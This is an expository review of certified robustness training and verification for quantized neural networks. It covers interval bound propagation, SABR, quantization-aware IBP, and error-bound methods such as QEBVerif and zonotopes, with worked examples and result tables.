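# Certified training for quantized neural networks

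## Certified robustness, certified training and quantization

Certified training trains a neural network so that, for many inputs, a mathematical proof shows that small changes to the input cannot alter the network's answer. Quantization converts a network from the 32-bit floating-point numbers used in training to low-bit integers, which cheap hardware can process with little energy. Researchers developed the two techniques largely separately. Combining them is harder than it looks, but a product that needs both the guarantee and the small hardware has to do so.

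Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Such a network takes pixel values as a list of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces one score, or logit, per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse.

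### Resisting attacks and having a proof

Changing every pixel of an image by a few percent is enough to fool most modern classifiers, as Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, point out. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. To define robustness against them, take an input x with correct label y and a radius ε. The network f is robust at x if

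argmax f(x′) = y for every x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

The allowed inputs form a box around x. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 2/255 means each value can change by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

One way to test a network's robustness is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. Adversarial training uses the points found this way as training examples. However, PGD can miss misclassified inputs that exist in the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten eight. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10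 random restarts found only inputs that the network still classified as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two. Withstanding an attack therefore shows robustness only to that attack, whereas a proof covers every input in the box. This distinction is central to the definitions in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024).

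The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very wide. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. The first, which they trained adversarially, had a standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 88.67% and an accuracy of 72.41% under a strong suite of attacks. Its certified accuracy (the share of test images proved to be classified correctly everywhere within the radius) was estimated at about zero, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds for each. The second network, which came from certified training, had a standard accuracy of 79.21%, an accuracy under attack of 68.39% and a certified accuracy of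 65.08%. The first network may still be robust on most of the images it classified correctly under attack, but this cannot be proved in reasonable time.

Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as on the network. A sound verifier never reports that a network is robust when it is not. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. A certificate is only useful if the verifier is sound, but completeness can be traded for speed, because exact verification is NP-hard and can take far longer as networks grow. Incomplete verifiers compute quick, approximate bounds. Many complete ones use the same kind of bounds and split the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too weak to give an answer. When time runs out, Gowal and colleagues follow the cautious convention of counting the image as attackable. Certified accuracy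 is then a lower limit on the share of images at which the network is robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest useful verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the box around the input. Write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half its width. At the input, the centre is x and every radius is ε. A layer's matrix multiplication then gives

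μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. The signs go because the worst case can combine changes in opposite directions. Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3c + 1, where a has centre 0.5, c has centre 0.4 and both have radius 0.1. The new centre is 0.8. The new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the output lies between 0.3 and 1.3, and it reaches 1.3 when a is at its highest and c at its lowest. The ReLU step is easier still. Since the ReLU never decreases as its input rises, applying it to the lower and upper bounds gives the new bounds. At the last layer, if the lower bound of the correct logit is above the upper bound of every other logit, the network is robust at x. A slightly sharper version bounds the differences between logits directly, by merging the subtraction into the last matrix.

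These bounds are safe, since no input in the box can push a neuron outside its interval, but they are loose because IBP does not track how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both carry the value computed above, which lies between 0.3 and 1.3, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP treats the two values as independent and returns the interval from −1 to 1.

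Looseness of this sort can make a proof fail. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tiny network that is robust if the wrong class's score minus the right one's stays below zero. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, so the network is robust, but the IBP bound is 0.6, so IBP cannot prove it. The looseness grows with depth. In the networks they measured, most matrix and convolutional layers multiplied the width of the boxes by between 10 and 100, and the ReLU layers in between undo only a small part of that growth.

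### From verification to certified training

It would seem to follow that IBP is useless for networks of any size, and for a network trained in the ordinary way it often is. Gowal and colleagues got round this by training the network to suit the verifier. They take the logits in the worst combination the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower bound l_y and every other class i at its upper bound u_i, and feed them into the usual cross-entropy loss. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write the result compactly:

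loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_y)), summed over the wrong classes i.

This number is never smaller than the true worst-case loss in the box. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which is never larger than the true worst case. Because the bounds are computed with multiplications, additions and ReLUs, gradient descent can reduce them like any other loss. This makes verification part of the training objective and moves the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

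IBP is fast because propagating the bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per pass over the training data, compared with 1.5 for standard training and 8.5 for adversarial training. The networks also adapt surprisingly well to the crude bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, IBP alone showed that the error rate under the worst allowed changes was at most 68.44%, and an exact solver lowered this bound only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, 55.88% against 49.98%, so IBP alone failed to certify about 6% of the images that the solver could.

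Training with the full radius from the first step tends to go wrong because the bounds of an untrained network are too wide to give much guidance. Training therefore starts at ε = 0, where the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones and the loss is the standard one, and ε is then raised slowly to its target. Gowal and colleagues tested training without this schedule and concluded that the schedule is necessary. They also mix in the ordinary loss with a weight κ, which they lower from 1 to 1/2 during training. Later work largely dropped this second schedule. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched the settings systematically and found that plain IBP does considerably better than its reputation suggests when the κ schedule is restored and tuned.

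Tighter bounds mostly train worse networks, apparently because gradient descent has trouble minimising the loss they produce. IBP's wide boxes, however, constrain the network more than robustness requires, which lowers standard accuracy. SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, reduces this problem by running an attack to find a high-loss point, drawing a much smaller box around it inside the allowed region, and propagating only that box. The resulting loss is unsound, since the true worst case may lie outside the small box, but the certificate remains valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole radius. Methods built on SABR can also train with an unsound loss, provided the final check is sound.

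### From floating-point numbers to integers

So far the weights and activations have been real numbers. Quantization puts them on a grid. In the most common scheme, uniform quantization, the grid points are evenly spaced at a distance s, the scale. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the rule for signed 8-bit integers:

q = clamp(round(w / s), −128, 127),

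and the hardware treats the integer q as standing for the number s × q. The clamping is called saturation: anything beyond the largest or smallest representable number is set to that number.

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27 in absolute value. Dividing it by 127 gives a scale of 0.01. A weight of 0.743 is then 74.3 steps, which rounds to the integer 74 and represents 0.74. The error of 0.003 is within the maximum rounding error of half a step, 0.005. A value of 1.5 on the same grid would need the integer 150, so it saturates at 127 and represents 1.27, an error of 0.23. A larger scale would prevent this saturation but allow larger rounding errors.

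Many devices further restrict the scale s to powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two only shifts an integer's bits. With s = 1/64, an 8-bit integer has two bits before the binary point, including the sign bit, and six after it. This fixed-point format, called Q2.6, covers −2 to about 1.98, and the weight 0.743 becomes 48/64, or 0.75.

Activations are quantized the same way. An integer layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds up the products in a wider register, typically 32 bits. It then scales the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer, rounding and saturating again. A small change in the input may therefore leave an activation unchanged or move it by a whole quantization step.

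Engineers accept all this because integers need much less memory and energy. According to Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, 8-bit integers need a quarter of the memory of 32-bit floating-point numbers, about a twentieth of the energy per multiplication and as little as a thirtieth per addition. They also remove the need for a floating-point unit, which takes up chip area and power that are scarce in a small battery-powered device.

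Some chips run only networks that follow fixed arithmetic rules. In *ShiftQAT*, Buyuksolak, Okman and Ulkar (2026) describe the MAX7800x accelerators made by their employer, Analog Devices. A network compiles for these accelerators only if it uses signed 8-bit activations, 8-bit biases, weights of at most 8 bits, power-of-two scales, one preset shift per layer and no floating-point operations.

Post-training quantization is one of two ways to produce an integer network. It runs a few sample inputs through a trained floating-point network to choose the scales, then converts the network. This is quick, and Nagel and colleagues report that at 8 bits it usually keeps accuracy close to the floating-point level. With fewer bits the errors grow, and compact networks often lose the most accuracy.

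Quantization-aware training takes more effort. It simulates rounding and saturation in the forward pass so that gradient descent can find weights that tolerate them. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of rounding in the backward pass as 1 for values inside the representable range and 0 outside it. This is mathematically incorrect but works well in practice. The weights are still stored and updated in floating point, and only their simulated quantized values lie on the grid.

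That imitation varies in how closely it matches the hardware. ShiftQAT, the training method for the MAX7800x chips, recomputes each layer's scale at every step on the power-of-two grid that the hardware uses, so the trained network translates directly into integers and shifts. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Buyuksolak and colleagues stayed within 2.9 percentage points of floating-point accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made that comparison with 32-bit biases, as is customary in the field, but the chip stores biases in 8 bits. Even when a training method is designed for specific hardware, the network whose accuracy is published can therefore differ from the one that runs on the chip.

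A discrepancy of that size may hardly matter for an accuracy figure, but it matters more for a proof, which applies to one particular function. Lechner and colleagues show formally that the same trained parameters define one function in exact real arithmetic, another in 32-bit floating point and yet another in k-bit integers. The derivation of IBP above used exact real arithmetic, and Xu and Singh observe that certified training has mostly targeted full-precision networks. The device computes the integer function, and Lechner and colleagues' quantization-aware IBP (QA-IBP) computes the bounds for that arithmetic instead. This raises the question of which function training should target if the guarantee is meant to hold for the device.

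## Whether a floating-point certificate survives quantization

A floating-point certificate describes the network before conversion to integers, and the rounded network may give a different answer somewhere in the box. Without this problem, the simplest way to get a certified integer network would be to train and certify it in floating point, where the tools are most mature, and convert it at the end. Exact verification of the integer network is also harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, showed that verifying a quantized network bit for bit is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying an idealized network over the real numbers is in NP, a class of problems that researchers believe to be easier.

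### Robustness at different bit widths

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, gave the first exact measurement of this effect. They trained a small classifier on MNIST handwritten digits in the ordinary way, with 890 neurons counting the inputs and a standard accuracy of 94.7%. They then converted it to integers at each width from 6 to 10 bits. For each version, they wrote every multiplication, shift and clamp as a logical formula over bits and used a solver to search for an allowed image that the network misclassifies. Because the formula matches the integer arithmetic exactly, the solver returns either a proof that no such image exists or a real counterexample. They checked the original network with a second verifier, Reluplex, which assumes exact real arithmetic. Its proofs therefore do not strictly cover even the floating-point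 program, whose results depend on the order of operations.

The radius was only one or two grey levels out of 255. Every run finished within 16 hours for 244 of the 300 images tested, and Reluplex proved the original network robust at 223 of those. After conversion to 10 or 9 bits, one of the 223 proofs no longer held. Seven failed at 8 bits, 16 at 7 bits, and 61 at 6 bits. Much of the loss at 6 bits was ordinary inaccuracy, since the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of the unaltered images correctly. The 8-bit network still classified 92.2% correctly, so a check of standard accuracy alone would have shown little wrong.

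Errors also occurred in the other direction. The 8-bit network was robust on one image where the original network was not, and about a tenth of the attacks that Reluplex found did not fool the 8-bit network. Robustness also does not improve steadily with precision. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network was robust but the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. Rounding behaves the same way. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit after the binary point, to 1/4 with two bits and to 3/8 with three. If the network's answer changes when this value drops below 0.3, the answer is right with one or three bits and wrong with two. A proof of robustness at one bit width therefore does not guarantee robustness at another, even a wider one.

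The same method can check properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible gap between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. The gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout.

Such exact checks are slow. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. On a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, every check at 7 bits or more timed out.

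### Certified networks after conversion to 8 bits

Giacobbe's network did not undergo certified training, and the radius was far below those targeted in certified training. In a more direct test, Xu and Singh trained networks with SABR, which propagates small boxes around high-loss points, then converted them to 16-bit floating point (fp16) and 8-bit integers (int8) and certified them again. In the table, CNN7 is a seven-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18 is a deeper standard design. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

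| Network, data and radius | Before conversion | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7, MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 96.14 / 81.12 | 93.45 / 56.14 |
| CNN7, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 96.24 / 74.28 | 88.25 / 15.23 |
| CNN7, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 62.83 | 67.18 / 31.25 | 68.28 / 17.86 |
| CNN7, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 45.35 / 12.11 | 42.18 / 1.12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 62.45 / 45.32 | 58.67 / 41.23 |
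| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet, 4/255 | 32.45 / 18.67 | – | 29.34 / 16.45 |

CNN7 loses most of its certificates after quantization. At the larger radius on each dataset, certified accuracy falls from 93.40% to 15.23% and from 35.13% to 1.12%. Some of the images that lose their certificates may still be robust, but that doesn't help someone who needs a certificate.

The fp16 column, however, gives reason to doubt that 8-bit arithmetic alone is responsible. Converting an ordinary weight to fp16 changes it by at most about 0.05%. It would be surprising if such a small change lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 12 points, and more surprising that the much coarser int8 version did slightly better. As described earlier, Nagel and colleagues found that even 8-bit conversion usually leaves accuracy close to the floating-point level. Something in the conversion procedure may also have reduced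 accuracy.

The rounding rule is one possible cause of the losses. Xu and Singh's general quantization formula, given in an appendix, rounds down, but one of their proofs assumes rounding to the nearest grid point. Compared with rounding to nearest, rounding down doubles the largest possible error. It also shifts every weight in the same direction, so errors in a long sum accumulate instead of partly cancelling. It is unclear from their description of the experiments which rule produced these rows, and rounding down on an integer grid would not explain the fp16 losses.

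The ResNet-18 results are also evidence against a general collapse. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ResNet-18 has a certified accuracy of 41.23% in int8, only about four points below its fp16 figure, while CNN7 drops by more than 13 points from fp16 to int8. The comparison is incomplete because Xu and Singh list no figure for this ResNet-18 before conversion. They do list one for TinyImageNet, where conversion to int8 lowers certified accuracy by 2.22 points from 18.67%. They certified the ResNet-18 networks with an incomplete verifier and CNN7 with a complete one, which should, if anything, have favoured CNN7.

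The conversion procedure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CNN7 networks trained with CACTUS, Xu and Singh's own method, kept most of their certified accuracy under the same conversions. SABR's loss does not discourage weights whose guarantee depends on their exact values. The safest reading is that a certified network can lose nearly all its certificates in an 8-bit conversion, but that how many it loses depends heavily on the architecture and the conversion method.

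*Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict even this. It reports that quantized networks kept between 98.63% and 99.69% of the original networks' robustness. Duncan and colleagues used ordinary training for two small networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers, and converted them to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite. Standard accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10.

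Their measure of robustness was much weaker, though. A verifier called DLV changed individual pixels in fixed steps, up to a limit on the total change, and accepted the original network as robust at an image if the network classified every altered version correctly. Duncan and colleagues then ran the quantized network on the same altered versions. In one MNIST setting, it classified all of them correctly for 2,312 of the 2,323 images (99.53%) at which DLV had accepted the original network. This tests a finite set of chosen points and proves nothing about the rest of the region. DLV also makes fairly large changes to a limited number of pixels, whereas a box allows small changes to every pixel at once.

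In int8, the SABR network for MNIST at radius 0.3 kept at most 16% of its certificates and the ResNet-18 for TinyImageNet at most 88%. Giacobbe's 8-bit network kept 97% of its proofs for perturbations of one or two grey levels. The high percentages come from easier verification problems or from networks that tolerated the conversion better. Even in the Heriot-Watt study, 11 of the 2,323 images failed, and the original network's verdict doesn't show which ones, so a high average survival rate is not enough to certify a particular image.

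*On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, examines whether certified robustness transfers through knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network has entirely new weights, so despite its title, the paper provides no evidence about rounding the weights of an existing network.

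### Carrying a certificate over with an error bound

There is a way to rescue a floating-point certificate without hoping for the best. Write z_k(x′) for the floating-point network's logit for class k at input x′, and ẑ_k(x′) for the quantized network's. Suppose that two things hold at every x′ in the box. The correct logit z_y exceeds every other logit z_i by at least m, and quantization moves each logit by at most δ. In the worst case the correct logit falls by δ while a rival rises by δ, so

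ẑ_y(x′) − ẑ_i(x′) ≥ m − 2δ.

Suppose the floating-point network has a certified margin m on an input box, and quantization changes each logit by at most δ there. The quantized network is robust on the same box if m − 2δ is positive. For m = 0.30, the certificate therefore carries over whenever δ is below 0.15. At δ = 0.10, a margin of 0.10 remains. At δ = 0.20, the bound is −0.10 and no longer proves robustness, but this does not mean that an attack exists. To lose the whole margin, both logits would have to move by nearly their maximum in opposite directions, at an input where the original margin was already close to its smallest.

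The margin is usually easy to get. IBP and similar methods return a lower bound on the difference between logits, which can be used directly as m. A complete verifier that returns only yes or no can check whether the difference stays above 2δ instead of above zero. δ is harder to get, because it has to hold at every input in the box and for every class. Engineers commonly compare the two networks on test images after a conversion, but this gives the error only at those images.

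An error interval can give a tighter bound than a single δ. If the error in each logit lies between −a and b, the correct logit loses at most a and a rival gains at most b. The conversion therefore reduces the margin by at most a + b, the width of the interval. Researchers in this area usually report such widths, which can be compared directly with m.

### Bounding the error over a whole box

Bounding the outputs of both networks separately and subtracting gives a much wider error interval than necessary, because the subtraction treats the two outputs as independent, just as IBP does with neurons. The interval can be wide even if the outputs never differ by more than 0.01 at the same input.

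*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) avoids this by following the difference itself from layer to layer. For each neuron, the difference before the activation function has four sources: the error from the previous layer and the rounding of the weights, the bias and the neuron's result. In the paper's worked example, a neuron has no bias and weights of 1.2 and −0.2, which a 4-bit format rounds to 1.25 and −0.25. For the lower bound on the difference, the input error contributes −0.059, the weight errors −0.010 and the rounding of the result −0.125, for a total of −0.194. Most of the error in this neuron comes from rounding its result, which an analysis of the weights alone would miss.

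The activation function then has to be handled in separate cases, because the floating-point network applies a ReLU and the quantized one also caps values at the top of its range. QEBVerif has a simple version that uses intervals and a symbolic version that expresses the error bounds as linear functions of the inputs. The symbolic version is slower but usually gives tighter bounds. If neither proves the desired bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, solving this program determines whether the bound holds, so QEBVerif is complete as well as sound.

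Zhang and colleagues tested the method on one network from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They set 25 tasks per radius, each requiring the error to stay below a limit between 0.05 and 0.4. At 8 bits, the symbolic analysis alone proved 24 of the 25 at a radius of 3 steps of the input grid (each step is 1/256), 18 at 6 steps and 5 at 26 steps. In some of the unproved tasks, the error may have actually exceeded the limit.

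On MNIST the widths grow quickly with the size of the network. At 8 bits and a radius of 3 grey levels, the symbolic analysis gave an average width of 1.02 for one hidden layer of 100 neurons, 3.48 for three such layers and 6.20 for four layers of 1,024. If the other logits have similar errors, the certified margin must exceed these widths. The classification version of the tool bounds only the error of the predicted class, so using m − 2δ also requires bounding the error of every other class, whose logit could otherwise rise by any amount.

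A newer method replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that capture how neurons depend on each other. It writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which each vary between −1 and 1 and can be shared between neurons. The neuron 2a − 3c + 1 from the earlier example becomes 0.8 + 0.2e₁ − 0.3e₂, where e₁ represents the uncertainty in a and e₂ the uncertainty in c. Subtracting this neuron from itself gives exactly zero, whereas IBP gave the interval from −1 to 1.

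*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends zonotopes to integer arithmetic. It treats rounding and saturation as one operation and encloses it in a straight band, which adds one noise term per neuron. For a value within the representable range, the band is the value plus or minus half a quantization step. A tighter variant adds constraints, such as requiring the result to lie between zero and the largest representable number, and solves small linear programs at the end.

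The methods were compared on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, always around the same input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval and the average time.

| Radius in input steps | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6 | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13 | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19 | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
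| 26 | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave much narrower intervals than QEBVerif's symbolic analysis in less than half the time. QEBVerif was tighter at radii of 13 steps and above. With 10-bit networks, it was already tighter at 6 steps, by 2.8 to 3.7. Unconstrained zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds but were looser than constrained ones at every radius.

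The reversal probably occurs because Debbas and colleagues analyze the two networks separately and subtract the results only at the end. At a radius of 19 steps, their bounds changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, although 6-bit rounding is 16 times as coarse as 10-bit rounding. The bounds at that radius apparently measure the looseness that builds up inside each analysis and hardly reflect quantization. Giving both networks the same noise terms for the input made almost no difference on average, so the looseness probably arises in the hidden layers.

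None of these averages is small enough that many certificates would survive. Zhang and colleagues set limits of at most 0.4 on the same benchmark, or a width of 0.8, and even the smallest average in the table is 1.4. QEBVerif's exact second stage could tighten the result, but Debbas and colleagues left it out of the comparison because of the computation it requires.

### A single check for equilibrium networks

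For a monotone operator equilibrium network, a single number, γ, determines whether a floating-point certificate survives quantization. The network applies one update repeatedly, with a weight matrix W, instead of passing its input through a stack of layers. Its output is the fixed point at which the activations stop changing. The network is well defined only if a unique fixed point exists and the iteration reaches it. Both conditions hold if γ, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, is positive, where I is the identity matrix.

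Quantization changes W by an error matrix ΔW. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) proves that γ falls by at most the spectral norm ‖ΔW‖, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. If ‖ΔW‖ is below γ, the quantized network still has a unique fixed point, and iteration with a suitable step size still converges to it. The relative shift of the fixed point is then at most ‖ΔW‖ / (γ − ‖ΔW‖).

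One test of this check, which requires the norm of the quantization error to be below γ, used an MNIST network with 100 hidden units and γ = 0.227. At 3 and 4 bits the error norm was 5.36 and 2.66 times γ, and the iteration failed to converge. At 5 bits the norm was 1.25 times γ but the iteration still converged, so failing the check does not prove that the network is broken. At 8 bits the norm was 0.035, well below γ, and accuracy was 98.24%, against 98.22% before quantization. The check should use the norm of the actual error, because assuming the worst possible rounding for every weight would give 0.39 at 8 bits, and the network would fail.

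This guarantee concerns convergence, not adversarial robustness. At 8 bits, the fixed point can move by up to 18% under the bound. One would still have to translate that shift into a δ for the logits and compare δ with a certified margin. In Li and colleagues' tests on individual images, the actual shift was 3 to 10 times smaller than the bound.

Ordinary layered networks have no comparable shortcut. QEBVerif and the zonotope method both have to bound the quantized network's values to compute an error bound. Those same bounds can be used to check directly whether the correct logit remains the largest, without using the floating-point network. Using the floating-point network is worthwhile mainly when its margin is large and the available bounds on the quantized network are too loose for the direct check to succeed.

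## Bounding the outputs of an integer network

QA-IBP applies IBP directly to the integer arithmetic, without using a floating-point certificate. Its guarantee therefore covers exactly the arithmetic its equations describe.

### One layer in integer arithmetic

Lechner and colleagues define an integer layer as follows. A neuron receives integers x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer and has integer weights w₁, w₂, … and an integer bias b. It computes

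x′ = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b,

x″ = ⌊x′ · M⌋,

y = σ(min(2^N − 1, x″)).

The first line is the weighted sum, which the hardware computes exactly in a wide register. The second line multiplies the sum by a scale M, typically a power of two such as 1/64, to bring it back to the 8-bit range. The floor brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to an integer, so 48.75 becomes 48 and −0.25 becomes −1. The third line saturates the result at 2^N − 1, which is 255 for N = 8, and applies the activation function σ. If σ is the ReLU, the output is an integer between 0 and 2^N − 1.

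The neuron rounds only once, after the whole sum. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) makes the same assumption, because practical implementations keep intermediate results in high precision. With a single rounding, the order of the additions doesn't matter unless the register overflows, which makes integer networks easier to analyse in this respect than floating-point ones.

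Lechner and colleagues describe the second line as rounding to the nearest fixed-point value, but the floor always rounds down. Rounding to the nearest integer would require adding 1/2 before taking the floor. Runtimes differ in which rule they use, and a certificate computed for one may not hold for the other.

### The fixed-point formats

The value each integer represents depends on where its fixed-point format places the binary point. Lechner and colleagues chose these formats before training and used the same ones in every layer. They used the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST datasets, the last of which contains small greyscale images of clothing.

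| Format | Used for | Step | Range if signed | Range if unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2.6 | weights | 1/64 (0.016) | −2 to 1.98 | 0 to 3.98 |
| Q5.3 | biases | 1/8 (0.125) | −16 to 15.88 | 0 to 31.88 |
| Q3.5 | activations, MNIST | 1/32 (0.031) | −4 to 3.97 | 0 to 7.97 |
| Q4.4 | activations, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1/16 (0.063) | −8 to 7.94 | 0 to 15.94 |

Weights and biases must be signed because a network needs negative ones. Lechner and colleagues don't state whether activations are signed or unsigned. If N is 8, the cap is 255, which matches the unsigned range. If N is 7, the cap is 127, which matches the upper half of the signed range. Anyone auditing such a network needs to know which range was used, because the largest possible activation differs by about a factor of two.

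Moving one bit from the right of the binary point to the left doubles both the range and the step size. Weights are mostly small, so a fine step matters more for them than a wide range. Activations need a wider range because they are sums of many terms. Their bounds need an even wider one, because an upper bound can reach the largest representable value while the actual activation is well below it, which causes problems in training.

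The formats also determine the scale M. The product of a Q2.6 weight and a Q3.5 activation has 6 + 5 = 11 bits after the binary point. The next layer uses inputs with 5, so the neuron has to drop 6 bits, which means M = 1/64. With Q4.4 activations, the product has 10 bits after the point and the next layer uses inputs with 4, so M is again 1/64.

A Q5.3 bias has 3 fractional bits and must be multiplied by 256 before it can be added to a sum with 11 fractional bits (by 128 with Q4.4 activations). The layer equations of Debbas and colleagues include this shift. The first line of the QA-IBP layer leaves it out, so b there only makes sense as the shifted bias. The biases are also rather coarse, since one step of 0.125 moves a Q3.5 activation by four steps. According to Park and colleagues, quantized networks often keep their biases in high precision and use fewer bits only for the weights.

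### The interval rules and their soundness

QA-IBP bounds the weighted sum as ordinary IBP does. It then passes the lower and upper bounds separately through the rest of the layer, multiplying each by M, taking the floor, saturating and applying the activation function. The two results are the neuron's new bounds.

This is sound because none of these later steps reverses the order of two numbers. If a ≤ b, then ⌊a⌋ ≤ ⌊b⌋, and the same holds for multiplying by a positive M and for capping at 2^N − 1. Lechner and colleagues also restrict σ to monotone functions, such as the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. So if the sum lies between its two bounds, the neuron's output lies between the results of applying these steps to those bounds. Repeating the argument layer by layer, from the input box to the scores, shows that every neuron stays within its interval for all allowed inputs.

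The argument fails if the activation function is not monotone. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function |x| equals 1 at both ends but 0 in the middle, so the endpoint values don't give the minimum. Requiring monotonicity excludes GELU, a popular activation function that dips slightly below zero before it rises. The restriction is mostly a convenience, though. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that the exact range is easy to compute for any function with finitely many rising and falling pieces, including GELU.

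Rounding and saturation do not loosen the bounds. The extreme values of the sum occur at corners of the box, which are valid integer inputs, so a single neuron reaches both of its bounds if its inputs can vary independently. The looseness comes from dependencies between neurons in later layers, as in ordinary IBP.

The final test, also taken from ordinary IBP, is whether the lower bound of the predicted class is strictly above the upper bound of every other class.

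### A worked example

Take a last layer with two inputs, 100 and 60, and no biases. The weights are (48, −32) for class 1 and (−16, 64) for class 2, and the scale is 1/64. Read as Q2.6 numbers, the weights are 0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1. The scores are

class 1: (48 × 100 − 32 × 60) / 64 = 2,880 / 64 = 45,

class 2: (−16 × 100 + 64 × 60) / 64 = 2,240 / 64 = 35,

so the network predicts class 1. Now let each input change by up to 4. The sum for class 1 can move by (48 + 32) × 4 = 320 in either direction, and the sum for class 2 by (16 + 64) × 4 = 320 as well. If the inputs can change by only 3, both sums can move by 240.

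| Allowed change | Class 1: sum | Class 1: score | Class 2: sum | Class 2: score | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 2,640 to 3,120 | 41 to 48 | 2,000 to 2,480 | 31 to 38 | 41 > 38, certified |
| ±4 | 2,560 to 3,200 | 40 to 50 | 1,920 to 2,560 | 30 to 40 | 40 > 40 is false, not certified |

In the first row the floor has done some work: 2,640 / 64 is 41.25 and 3,120 / 64 is 48.75.

The test fails at ±4 because of a tie, not because the bounds are loose. At the input (96, 64), which the box allows, both sums are 2,560 and both scores are 40, so the network's answer depends on how it breaks ties. Lechner and colleagues assume that the class with the smallest index wins, which is class 1. Under that rule, the network is robust on the whole box, but the test fails to certify it. If the two classes were listed in the opposite order, the tie would go to the wrong class and (96, 64)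 would be an adversarial example.

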